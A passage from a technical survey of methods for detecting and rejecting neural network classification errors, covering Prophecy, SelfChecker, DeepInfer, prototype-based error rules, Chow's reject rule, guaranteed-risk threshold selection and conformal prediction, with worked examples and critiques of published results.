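The perfect training precision is no evidence in the rules' favour. Prophecy keeps only pure paths, so every rule has a training precision of 100%, including rules that overfit, meaning that they match accidental patterns in the training data. With 263,168 neurons and only 348 training images, such accidents are easy to find. Suppose that no neuron had anything to do with errors. For a single neuron, the chance that the five images with the highest values would all be among the 48 training errors is

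(48/348) · (47/347) · (46/346) · (45/345) · (44/344) ≈ 1/24,000

This could happen at the lowest values as well as the highest, which gives 526,336 opportunities, so we would expect about 22 cases by chance. Each would look like a perfect error rule covering five images. The actual rule combines three conditions, each chosen from all the neurons, and covers 21 images.

Gopinath and colleagues also trained a tree with separate labels for misclassified cars and misclassified trucks. Its two error rules flagged 12 test images, but only 4 had the predicted kind of error. The researchers still see potential in the approach, but these tests do not show that it can detect CLIP's errors.

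### The 2024 replicability study

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues had earlier tested Prophecy as an error detector on smaller networks and compared it with two other methods, SelfChecker and DeepInfer. Two of the four researchers had helped develop Prophecy.

#### SelfChecker and DeepInfer

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) bases SelfChecker on the observation that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in an inner layer and then changes it. For each class and layer, SelfChecker estimates a density by placing a small Gaussian bump on every training example and adding up the bumps. For a new input, it infers a class from each layer by choosing the one with the highest density. If the inferred class differs from the network's output in at least half of the selected layers,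 SelfChecker raises an initial alarm, which a second check can cancel. In one example, a network labelled a handwritten 6 as "1", although the classes inferred from its three convolutional layers were 1, 6 and 6.

SelfChecker chooses the layers separately for each predicted class, using validation images. Across ten combinations of network and dataset, it caught an average of 60.6% of errors and rejected 2.0% of correct predictions. Xiao and colleagues compared it with three other detectors but not with softmax confidence. They dismissed confidence because 75% of one network's wrong predictions had confidence above 70%, but Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show that confidence can rank predictions well even when its values are too high.

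*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, which starts from a desired output, such as a value of at least 0.95, and works backwards through the layers to derive limits on each input feature. It does not learn these limits from examples of errors. DeepInfer then compares violations of the limits with a threshold set on validation data. Most weight matrices have no exact inverse, so it uses a least-squares approximation, and the limits are therefore estimates rather than guarantees.

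#### Problems with reproducing the results

Pinconschi and colleagues used 29 small networks for tabular data on bank customers, credit, house prices and diabetes, and one CIFAR-10 network. They reproduced SelfChecker's results on the only network that came with SelfChecker's code. For DeepInfer, they matched the published results on diabetes and house prices but not on bank customers or credit. DeepInfer's code contained several versions of the same script, one missing a branch, and some scripts read precomputed values from a file.

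They also found that the DeepInfer paper was inconsistent about whether a "positive" meant an error or a correct prediction. Its main result, a recall of 98%, may therefore be the share of correct predictions that DeepInfer accepted rather than the share of errors it caught.

Prophecy ran on both image and tabular data without changes. Pinconschi and colleagues had to apply DeepInfer to an inner layer before it could process images, and they had to adjust the covariance matrix before SelfChecker's density estimates worked on tabular data.

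#### Results, with a correction

The study's tables contain an inconsistency. The first bank network made 202 errors, but the table lists 597 errors detected by DeepInfer. In every row for DeepInfer and Prophecy, the true positives and true negatives add up to the number of predictions the network got right, as they would if the true and false positives were swapped. The table below reverses this apparent swap for the CIFAR-10 network, which made 1,955 errors and 8,045 correct predictions. SelfChecker's published counts add up correctly.

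| Method | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected | Correct lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,251 | 239 | 0.2 |
| Prophecy | 186 | 91 | 0.5 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 1,423 | 1,511 | 1.1 |
| DeepInfer, adapted | 1,492 | 3,938 | 2.6 |

SelfChecker did best by a wide margin. It accepted 85% of the predictions and lowered the error rate among them from 19.6% to 8.3%. The study did not test the simplest baseline, softmax confidence, on this network, so it is unclear how much of this improvement that baseline would also have achieved.

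The correction matters most for DeepInfer. Pinconschi and colleagues compared the methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for random guessing. They reported 0.63 for DeepInfer on this network, close to SelfChecker's 0.68, but the corrected counts give only 0.22. They also ranked DeepInfer first on the tabular data, with an average of 0.41 compared with 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. Those averages are unreliable too, both because of the apparent swap and because SelfChecker's rows imply 538 errors for every bank network, although most of these networks made about 200.

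Prophecy initially caught only a tenth of the errors on CIFAR-10. Pinconschi and colleagues attribute this to the network's high accuracy on its training data, which left the tree few errors to learn from. When they balanced the correct and incorrect examples, Prophecy caught 73% of the errors but also rejected 19% of the correct predictions. Xiao and colleagues similarly attribute the weaker results of ConfidNet, an additional network trained to estimate confidence, to overfitting caused by the small number of wrong predictions in the training data.

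SelfChecker's detection was better than Prophecy's, but it required much more time and memory. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker needed 32 minutes of preparation and over 40 gigabytes of memory, while Prophecy needed 2 minutes and about 4 gigabytes. Checking the test images took SelfChecker another 23 minutes and Prophecy 26 seconds.

### Error predictors without readable rules

One can write down a Prophecy rule, check it and try to prove it, but the rule may still mean little to a reviewer. For example, the CLIP error rule begins with the condition that neuron 139,445 has a value of at most −1.788, from which a reviewer learns nothing about the photograph. Rules over distances to prototypes are easier to interpret, because each condition refers to a group of similar examples. Two methods from 2026 replace readable rules with a second network trained to predict errors.

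Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), in *MetaErr*, train this second network on held-out images, each labeled by whether the first network classified it correctly. The second network predicts errors from the image alone, without the first network's embedding or scores. To test it on error-prone networks, they trained weak classifiers, with accuracies of 64% on CIFAR-10, 23% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on house numbers.

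At 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy among accepted predictions was 90.9% with softmax confidence, 91.5% with MetaErr and 92.5% with the average of the two. The 92.5% figure is impossible because the classifier labelled only 64.08% of the images correctly. Even if a detector accepted every correctly labelled image, its accuracy would be 64.08/70, or 91.5%. MetaErr alone matches this limit, which would make it essentially perfect at this coverage. The combined method also exceeds the corresponding limit on the other two datasets, so these results are weak evidence for any advantage over confidence.

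*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) instead monitors activations at five points in a CIFAR-10 network. The method treats them as signals and passes their frequency content and simple statistics to a small network that predicts errors. The idea is that frequency content changes more from layer to layer when the network is wrong, and it does, but by only 1.9% on average. If the values were Gaussian, this difference alone would give an AUROC of about 54%.

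The full detector's results depended heavily on the random starting point of its training, with three runs giving AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. Removing the set of frequency features used to measure layer-to-layer change raised the 90.9% result to 95.8%, although Arunan J cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time. On a smaller network, the detector reached only 51.9%.

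Arunan J reports a large advantage over softmax confidence, but confidence had an AUROC of only 50.5% in that test. It had an AUROC of over 90% in Hendrycks and Gimpel's and Gogulapati's tests on CIFAR-10, which suggests a problem with Arunan J's baseline or evaluation. Even the two successful runs did only about as well as confidence did in those earlier tests.

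## Logical error rules built from distances to prototypes

A logical error rule has the form "if the network predicts class k and condition q holds, suspect an error". Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, illustrate it with a network that gives each car two labels, its make and the manufacturer's home country. If the network labels a car both Toyota and US-made, at least one label must be wrong, and the rule withholds "Toyota":

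error(Toyota) ← predicts(Toyota) and predicts(US-made)

The arrow means that the left side follows whenever the right side is true. A rule can also join several conditions with "or", so that any one of them is enough. Engineers supply the candidate conditions, and an algorithm selects those that indicate errors in labelled data. Prophecy uses decision trees to find conditions on raw neuron values, whereas here a condition can be anything the system can check, such as another label, the output of a second network, the colour of an object or the distance from an embedding to a prototype.

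### When a rule raises precision

Suppose the network labels 100 cars "Toyota" and is right about 80 of them, so its precision P is 0.80. A condition holds for 10 of the 100, so the flagged share s is 0.10. Six of those 10 are errors, so the share of errors among flagged predictions, c, is 0.60. Withholding the 10 leaves 76 correct predictions out of 90 and raises precision to 0.844, but it also removes 4 of the 80 correct predictions, or 5%.

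In general, NP out of N predictions are correct. The rule flags sN predictions, of which s(1 − c)N are correct, so the precision of the rest is

P′ = (NP − s(1 − c)N) / (N − sN) = (P − s(1 − c)) / (1 − s)

Subtracting P gives the change:

P′ − P = s/(1 − s) · (c − (1 − P))

The first factor is positive, so precision rises only if c exceeds 1 − P, which means errors must be more common among the flagged predictions than among all predictions of that class. In the example, c must exceed 20%.

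This requirement is weak, because flagging predictions at random gives c = 1 − P on average. A condition with c = 0.25 and s = 0.10 would also meet it, but would raise precision only from 80% to 80.6%. It would remove three correct predictions for each error, compared with 0.67 for the condition with c = 0.60.

A rule also lowers recall, which here is the share of real Toyotas that the network labels "Toyota". If R is the recall without the rule, the rule lowers it by s(1 − c)R/P. With 100 real Toyotas in the data, recall falls from 80% to 76%.

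In *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, Xi, Scaria and colleagues derived both formulas by counting predictions. Shakarian and colleagues proved them again with conditional probabilities, which shows that the formulas do not require the condition to be independent of anything else. They also proved that a condition that improves precision must be at least as common among wrong predictions as among all predictions. In the example, the condition holds for 6 of the 20 errors, or 30%, compared with 10% of all predictions.

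#### Rules on new data

The threshold 1 − P changes with the data. If fog lowers the network's precision to 0.30, c must exceed 0.70. A rule whose c stays at 0.60 then lowers precision slightly, to 0.289, even though most of its rejections are justified.

Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution invariant if it does not lower precision under any data distribution in a given set. They argue that logical contradictions clearly qualify. But a contradiction shows only that one of the labels is wrong, not which one. If the country is the wrong label in nine out of ten contradictions, c is only 0.10 for the Toyota rule, and withholding "Toyota" lowers precision from 80% to 78.9%. So engineers still have to measure c for each label, and c may change with the data.

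### Selecting conditions under a limit on lost recall

Xi and colleagues choose the conditions for each class with a greedy algorithm. The designer sets ε, the largest acceptable loss of recall:

1. Exclude every condition that would lower recall by more than ε on its own.
2. Add the condition that flags the most errors.
3. Exclude any remaining condition that would exceed the limit together with those already chosen.
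4. Add the condition that flags the most additional errors, and repeat until no condition is left.

Suppose ε is 0.05. With 100 real Toyotas, the rule may then flag at most five correct predictions.

| Condition | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

B exceeds the limit, so the algorithm starts with A. Suppose A already flags three of C's five errors but not its one correct prediction. Adding C brings the flagged totals to eight errors and five correct predictions. Precision rises to 75/87, or 86.2%, and recall falls to 75%, exactly at the limit.

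The algorithm never checks whether c exceeds 1 − P, so if the limit is loose, it can add conditions that flag mostly correct predictions and reduce precision.

In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) instead choose the conditions with the highest F1 score for detecting errors. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. They tested the method on images with labels at two levels, such as "tank" and "T-72". On a subset of ImageNet, it detected errors with an F1 of 78%, compared with 73% for the greedy algorithm and 69% for a second neural network trained to predict errors.

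Few of these detections can have come from contradictions like the one between Toyota and US-made. The network mislabelled about 300 of the 2,100 test images at the finer level, but its two labels contradicted each other in only 25 cases. Most of the useful conditions must have come from other networks, including a less accurate classifier and classifiers that each recognise a single class.

### Detecting an error without knowing the right answer

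Xi and colleagues applied their rules to GPS tracks, which a network sorts into walking, cycling, bus, car and train journeys. One type of condition holds if the speed exceeds the highest in the training data, and another uses a yes-or-no classifier for each class. For one of their three networks, the rules caught 98% of the errors, and 99% of the flagged predictions were wrong. That network's accuracy was 75.5%, so if the flagged predictions were withheld, fewer than 1% of the rest would be wrong.

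They also learned correction rules, which give flagged tracks a new label, but these helped much less. The same network's accuracy stayed at 75.5%, and the largest improvement for any network was from 74.7% to 76.0%.

Shakarian and colleagues explain why correction is harder. Suppose 80 of 100 "Dodge" predictions are right, and the system relabels 10 flagged "Toyota" predictions as "Dodge", five of them correctly. Precision for Dodge falls from 80% to 77% (85/110). They proved that precision falls whenever the new label is right less often than the network's existing predictions of that class. Relabelling also finds five more Dodges, so it can still be worthwhile if recall matters more than precision.

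Another option is to prompt the model again. In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025), rules check equations written by a language model. If a rule flags an error, the system sends the model a new prompt with the original question, its first answer and the conditions the answer violated.

### Conditions written by people

In *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019) translated the embeddings of a traffic-sign network into human-readable attributes. They described each of 43 signs by its shape, colour, pictogram and number, and by whether it is crossed out. These attributes have 49 possible values in total. A linear map, fitted on the training images, turns an embedding into a score for each value. The system describes the sign by the highest-scoring value of each attribute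 and rejects the prediction if no real sign fits that description.

In one case, the network labelled an "end of no overtaking" sign "no overtaking". The description was "round, red, crossed out, cars, no number", which matches no sign. The word "red" also suggested a possible cause, since the photograph had red colour fringes that were rare in the training images. However, the check cannot catch an error that produces a valid description, such as reading a speed limit of 60 as 80.

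Brunner and colleagues also computed a score from the angle between the 49 values and the attributes of the predicted sign. This score ranked errors slightly less well than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 100 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, but it needed only one run. The network made only about 100 errors, so small differences between methods are uncertain. The method depends on classes that people can describe by a few attributes, and the classes in CIFAR-10 are harder to describe this way than traffic signs.

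#### Aerial images in changing weather

In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) wrote conditions for aerial images of a simulated city. Their networks are object detectors that draw a box around each object they find and label it as a pedestrian, vehicle, nature or construction. One condition checks whether the colours inside the box are green, and another whether a pedestrian and a vehicle overlap. They trained one detector on clear weather and five others on rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves, then tested all six on mixed weather.

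| Detector, first test set | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Snow | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Dust | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Leaves | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Rain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The test set contains 11,117 objects, so these figures imply that the rules removed about 3,900 wrong detections and about 200 correct ones from the clear-weather detector's output, and about 700 wrong and 550 correct ones from the snow detector's. The rules made no difference to the last three detectors on any of the three test sets.

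### Conditions learned from prototypes

Some hand-written conditions need information that may not exist for a new place, such as a map showing which pixels belong to a street. Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, replaced them with a condition based on each detector's own embeddings:

1. Collect the embeddings of the detector's training detections in each class. Each embedding has 1,024 values.
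2. Group the embeddings of each class into three clusters with k-means, and store the cluster averages as prototypes. Four classes give 12 prototypes.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from a detection's embedding to each of the 12 prototypes.
4. Use a random forest to turn the 12 distances into a probability that the label is wrong.
5. Flag the label if this probability is at least τ.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, that combine their predictions. Leiva and colleagues trained a separate forest for each detector and class, using training detections marked as right or wrong. The algorithm that selects conditions then chooses τ. The resulting rule for vehicles reads:

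error(vehicle) ← predicts(vehicle) and error probability ≥ τ

Like the Trust Score, the forest can compare the distance to the predicted class with the distances to other classes. Three prototypes per class can also accommodate classes with several clusters, such as vehicles seen from different angles.

The idea of storing a small pool of vectors for each class comes from *LVP-CLIP* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which used it to classify images. On CIFAR-100, comparing an image with one average embedding per class gave 80.1% accuracy, while comparing it with all 500 training images in each class gave 78.2%. A few averages can therefore be enough to tell classes apart, although this does not show that they are enough to detect errors.

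Accidental patterns are less likely among twelve distances than among the 263,168 activations in Prophecy's CLIP experiment. However, the rule is only partly readable, because a reviewer can look at the training images nearest to a prototype but cannot tell from the rule how the forest combined the distances.

#### How many errors the prototypes catch

Averaged over the six detectors, four classes and 15 test sets with mixed weather, the forests had a precision of 74% and a recall of 19%. The clear-weather detector had the best results, with 88% and 25%, and the snow detector had the worst, with 61% and 13%. If the average figures applied to 1,000 predictions with 200 errors, the outcome would be as follows:

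| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 38 | 13 | 51 |
| Accepted | 162 | 787 | 949 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The error rate falls from 20% to 17%. The rules reject only about one correct prediction for every three errors they remove, but four-fifths of the errors remain.

Leiva and colleagues did not compare the forests with a confidence threshold, so the aerial tests do not show whether the forests improve on confidence alone. The detectors had already discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.7, which probably removed some of the easier errors before the rules ran. In Gogulapati's test, the distance to the predicted class's centre alone ranked errors with an AUROC of 82%, well below that of confidence. A forest uses more information than that distance, so it may do better.

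The tests also left out detections that matched no real object, such as a box around a shadow labelled "vehicle". Leiva and colleagues first removed all of these "ghost" boxes using the correct annotations, which a deployed system does not have. The tests on aerial images therefore measure how well the method handles real objects with wrong labels. Leiva and colleagues name the automatic detection of ghost boxes as future work.

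### Combining several detectors

If a rule withholds one detector's label for an object, another detector may still label the object correctly. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to recover some of the recall lost through rejection. For each detector and class, the system decides whether to accept the labels that the error rules did not flag. The goal is to keep as many labels as possible while limiting the number of conflicts, in which one object has two different labels.

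Suppose the rain detector labels ten objects "vehicle", the fog detector labels three of the same objects "construction", and conflicts may be at most 10% of the number of labels. Accepting everything gives 13 labels and 3 conflicts, or about 23%. If the fog detector's error rule withholds two of its three labels, 11 labels and 1 conflict remain, or about 9%. The system settles the remaining conflict by choosing the label with the higher confidence. Without the error rule, it would have to drop all of the fog detector's "construction" labels to keep the ten "vehicle" labels.

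An exact solver can find the best combination, and a faster greedy search considers one detector and class at a time. In the 2026 tests, the solver took 4 to 6 minutes per test set and the greedy search 2 to 20 seconds. The 2025 version, which used hand-written conditions, had an F1 score averaged across the 15 test sets that was about 14% higher than that of the best single detector.

#### Hand-written conditions and prototypes compared

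The 2026 study then replaced the hand-written conditions with prototypes and left the combination step unchanged. The final F1 scores were almost the same, and the largest reported difference on any test set was 0.0018. On the first test set, the scores were 0.7534 with hand-written conditions and 0.7538 with prototypes.

This is weak evidence that the two kinds of condition detect errors equally well, because the final score is a poor measure of the rules' quality. A simple vote, which uses no error rules and gives each object the label that most detectors chose, had an average F1 of 0.636, compared with 0.632 for the exact solver with prototypes.

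The two kinds of condition also flagged mostly different detections. On the first test set, at one setting of ε, at least one kind flagged 8,673 detections, but both flagged only 405 of them (4.7%). The prototype conditions flagged detections with unusual embeddings, while the hand-written conditions flagged objects with an implausible size or location. Withholding every detection that either kind flagged did not improve the final F1, because it removed too many correct labels.

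#### When the detectors agree on a wrong label

Comparing detectors reveals an error only if they disagree. Leiva and colleagues also tested the 2026 method on real aerial photographs, with one detector for colour images and one for infrared. The two detectors almost never gave the same object different labels, so the method had hardly any conflicts to resolve. Its F1 score was 0.672, the same as voting and slightly below the infrared detector alone, which scored 0.680.

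The method had a clearer advantage in a simulated attack on the six weather detectors. For a chosen share of objects, the attacker made three detectors give the same wrong label. With 20% of objects under attack, the exact solver and voting both had an average F1 of 0.57. At 90%, the solver's F1 was 0.42 and voting's was 0.35.

This attack may be unusually easy for prototype rules to detect, because it replaces the label but leaves the embedding unchanged. The embedding of a vehicle relabelled "construction" still lies near the vehicle prototypes. An attacker who altered the image could also move the embedding.

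## Choosing how many predictions to reject

Every score described so far needs a threshold to reject predictions. Many of the tests above use a threshold that lets 95% of known inputs pass. This makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't account for how serious the consequences of an error or a rejection are.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's rule, published in 1970, compares the two costs for each input. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a rejection costs R and a correct answer costs nothing. If the predicted label is right with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, while rejecting it costs R. The rule therefore accepts when

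(1 − p)E ≤ R, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − R/E

If the loss is 100 for an error and 5 for a rejection, the rule accepts only predictions that are at least 95% likely to be right. It accepts a prediction that is 97% likely to be right, because the expected loss from accepting it is 3, and rejects one that is 90% likely to be right, because the expected loss would be 10.

The same comparison works for groups of predictions. At these costs, rejecting a group lowers the total cost if more than one in 20 of its predictions is wrong, so it is worth losing up to 19 correct predictions to remove one error. The table applies this to Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network. The least confident of 10,000 predictions are rejected first, and each rejection costs 5 throughout.

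| Rejected | Errors accepted | Total cost if an error costs 100 | Total cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 708 | 70,800 | 7,080 |
| 1,000 | 283 | 33,300 | 7,830 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 19,800 | 10,980 |
| 3,000 | 43 | 19,300 | 15,430 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 25,800 | 25,080 |

When the penalty for an error is 100, rejecting 3,000 predictions gives the lowest total penalty of these options, even though 945 of the last 1,000 rejected were correct. When the penalty for an error is 10, rejecting nothing gives the lowest total. Rejecting a much smaller group of predictions that are more likely wrong than right might lower the total further.

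The harms of errors and rejections are often hard to measure in the same unit, for example when errors injure people and rejections take up staff time. A designer can then set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. All three rules accept the inputs with the lowest expected loss and differ only in the threshold.

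In *GCUL*, Fan, Zhang and Chen (2026) use the ratio R/E to judge a rejection rule based on embeddings. They cluster the embeddings of short texts, relabel the cluster with the most mixed emotions as "uncertain", and retrain the classifier with this extra class. On one dataset, the retrained classifier rejected just under 9% of the texts, and accuracy on the rest rose from 89.4% to 95.0%. By their formula, rejecting these texts is worthwhile if a rejection does less than about 62% (5.6/9) as much harm as an error.

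### Turning a distance into an error rate

Chow's rule requires a probability, not a distance. In Gogulapati's test, the average distance from the predicted class's centre was 0.56 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. These averages do not show whether 2% or 20% of the predictions at a distance of 0.65 are wrong.

Softmax scores have the form of probabilities, but they often overstate how likely a prediction is to be correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

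The threshold can be chosen by measuring error rates on calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Suppose 1% of the calibration predictions are wrong when the distance is below 0.5, 4% when it is between 0.5 and 0.6, 9% when it is between 0.6 and 0.7, and 30% when it is larger. If a wrong prediction costs 100 and a rejection costs 5, the threshold should be about 0.6. A single threshold works well if the error rate consistently rises with distance. Otherwise, it will reject some safe predictions and accept some risky ones.

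### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots coverage on the horizontal axis, from 0% to 100%, and selective risk on the vertical axis. Each threshold on a score gives one point, so the curve shows all the trade-offs available with that score.

The rule accepts every prediction at the right-hand end of the curve, so the curve's height there is the classifier's ordinary error rate, which is 7.1% for Gogulapati's network. With softmax confidence as the score, the curve falls to 3.1% at 90% coverage, 1.2% at 80% and 0.2% at 50%. Near the left-hand end, the rule accepts so few predictions that a single error can make the curve jump. The curve stops before zero coverage because the risk is undefined there.

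Two reference curves help in reading the risk-coverage curve. A random score gives a roughly flat line at 7.1% risk. A perfect score rejects all the errors first, so its risk stays at zero up to 92.9% coverage and then rises to 7.1% at full coverage. Which point on the curve to use depends on how harmful errors are compared with rejections, or on a limit set for risk or coverage.

### Costs when some inputs are unknown

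Chow's rule treats all errors alike, but labelling an unknown input may do more harm than confusing two known classes. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) distinguishes three errors. A false acceptance gives an unknown input a known label, a misidentification gives a known input the wrong label, and a false rejection rejects a known input, even one the system would have mislabelled. Elsewhere, the term "false rejection" covers only rejected predictions that were correct.

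A door lock that recognises faces might estimate a 97% chance that the visitor is a particular resident, a 2% chance of another resident and a 1% chance of a stranger. Suppose the penalty is 100 for mistaking one resident for another, 5 for rejecting a resident and 0 for turning away a stranger. Rejecting then has an expected penalty of 0.99 × 5, or about 5. If the penalty for admitting a stranger is 100, accepting has an expected penalty of 2 + 1 = 3, so the lock should open. If that penalty is 1,000, the expected penalty of accepting rises to 2 + 10 = 12, so the lock should stay shut.

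Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for such cases. It accepts an input x when

r(x) + (A − B) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) ≤ R

Here r(x) is the expected loss from a wrong label if the input is known, and R is the loss from rejecting a known input. A and B are the losses from accepting and rejecting an unknown input, and π is the share of unknown inputs. g(x) is the ratio of x's probability among unknown inputs to its probability among known ones. With no unknown inputs, π is zero and the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

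Suppose r(x) is 2, R is 5, A is 100, B is 0 and g(x) is 1. If 1% of inputs are unknown, the left side is 3.0 and the rule accepts the input. If 10% are unknown, the left side is 13.1 and the rule rejects it. The best score therefore combines the risk of misclassification, which confidence measures fairly well, with unfamiliarity, which a distance can approximate. But π and g(x) depend on unknown inputs that the designer may never have seen. A nearest-neighbour distance estimates only how common an input is among the known data.

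Erlygin and colleagues tested how much the relative weights of different errors matter. They took recognition systems with fixed thresholds and ranked all the systems' decisions, including rejections, by expected loss, so that a person could check the riskiest first. They also added a penalty for rejecting poor-quality inputs, because a blurred photograph of a known person can look like one of a stranger. The ranking score is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. On a face recognition benchmark, with the system set to accept 10% of unknown faces, tuning the component weights on validation data raised the score from 0.44 with equal weights to 0.83. On photographs of whales and dolphins, tuning raised it from 0.76 to 0.88.

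The tuned weights maximise the ranking score, however, and may not reflect how much each type of error matters to a user. On a set of questions sorted by topic, almost all the errors were false rejections. Erlygin and colleagues found that the tuned score detected these with an AUROC of 90% but detected false acceptances with an AUROC of 20%, much worse than chance. A user who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances would have to choose the weights differently.

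### Selection with guaranteed risk

An error rate measured on calibration data is an estimate, and on a small sample it can be low by chance. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), which chooses a threshold with a safety margin. Its inputs are a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled calibration examples, a target risk r*, and δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The score can be anything that ranks predictions, including a negative distance.

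#### The binomial bound

Suppose a designer fixes a threshold in advance, and it accepts n calibration examples, of which k are wrong. If the true error rate among accepted predictions is b, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors is

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The upper bound is the value of b that makes this probability equal to δ. A higher error rate would make such a good result even less likely.

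With no errors, only the first term remains, so (1 − b)ⁿ = δ and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). For 299 accepted examples and δ = 5%, this is 0.997%. So if a threshold fixed in advance accepts 299 calibration examples without an error, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. With one error, it takes 473 accepted examples to keep the bound below 1%.

#### Searching for a threshold

A designer usually wants the loosest threshold that meets the target, which means trying several. If 13 thresholds each have a 5% chance of a bound that is too low, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 65%. SGR limits the number of attempts with a binary search and divides δ among them:

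1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence score.
2. Place the threshold at the middle example and compute the bound, using δ divided by the number of steps.
3. If the bound is below r*, try a looser threshold next. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
4. Halve the remaining range each time, and stop after log₂ m steps, rounded up.

With 5,000 examples, there are 13 steps. Dividing a δ of 5% by 13 raises the number of error-free examples needed for a 1% target from 299 to 554.

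SGR returns the last threshold it tried, even though that threshold's bound may be above the target. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) instead keeps the loosest threshold whose bound met the target, and rejects every prediction if none did. Another weakness of SGR is that its proof treats every threshold as fixed in advance, but the search chooses each one after seeing earlier results. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by listing the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels and dividing δ by the number of candidates. A designer can also pick one threshold on separate labelled data and test only that one, in which case δ doesn't need to be divided.

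#### Coverage at different targets

Geifman and El-Yaniv used softmax confidence as the score and set δ to 0.1%. The table shows the share of test images that SGR accepted.

| Target risk | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | not tested | 59.5% | 65.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network was wrong 6.5% of the time without rejection, so it reached low error targets by rejecting few images. On the harder datasets, a 2% error target meant rejecting about three-quarters of the images or more.

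The published bounds are too low for the stated confidence. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the percentages imply 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images. The reported bound is 0.99%, but the formula gives about 1.5% with δ at 0.1% and 13 steps. Every other bound in the table is also too low. The error rates on the test images were still close to the targets, but guaranteeing those targets with 99.9% confidence would have required lower coverage.

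#### Avoiding the correction

Dividing δ among many thresholds is wasteful because, as *I-CALM* (2026) notes, neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same examples. Fixed-sequence testing instead tests thresholds from strictest to loosest, each with the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can return a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

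The strictest thresholds may accept too few examples to pass, which ends the sequence immediately. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) therefore starts with the smallest set that could pass if it contained no errors. The task was to detect wrong answers from language models that reason step by step, using 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. Starting there raised average coverage from 5% to 16% when the target was three-quarters of the model's usual error rate.

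Balaji also shows that a valid guarantee can be misleading when calibration data are scarce. A calibration set for which no threshold passes counts as a success, because a rule that rejects everything makes no errors. If δ is 10% and a threshold passes for only 10% of calibration sets, all of those thresholds could be too loose without violating the guarantee. In one simulation, a threshold passed for 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the target, though mostly by a small margin.

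### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses calibration data to give a guarantee, but it returns a set of labels instead of accepting or rejecting one. A simple version works as follows:

1. For each of n calibration examples, compute 1 minus the softmax probability of the true label.
2. Sort these values and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, return every label whose softmax probability is at least 1 − q.

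If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, the set of predicted labels contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. An easy image might get {cat}, and an ambiguous one {cat, dog}. "Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the true label, not the share of predictions that a rule accepts.

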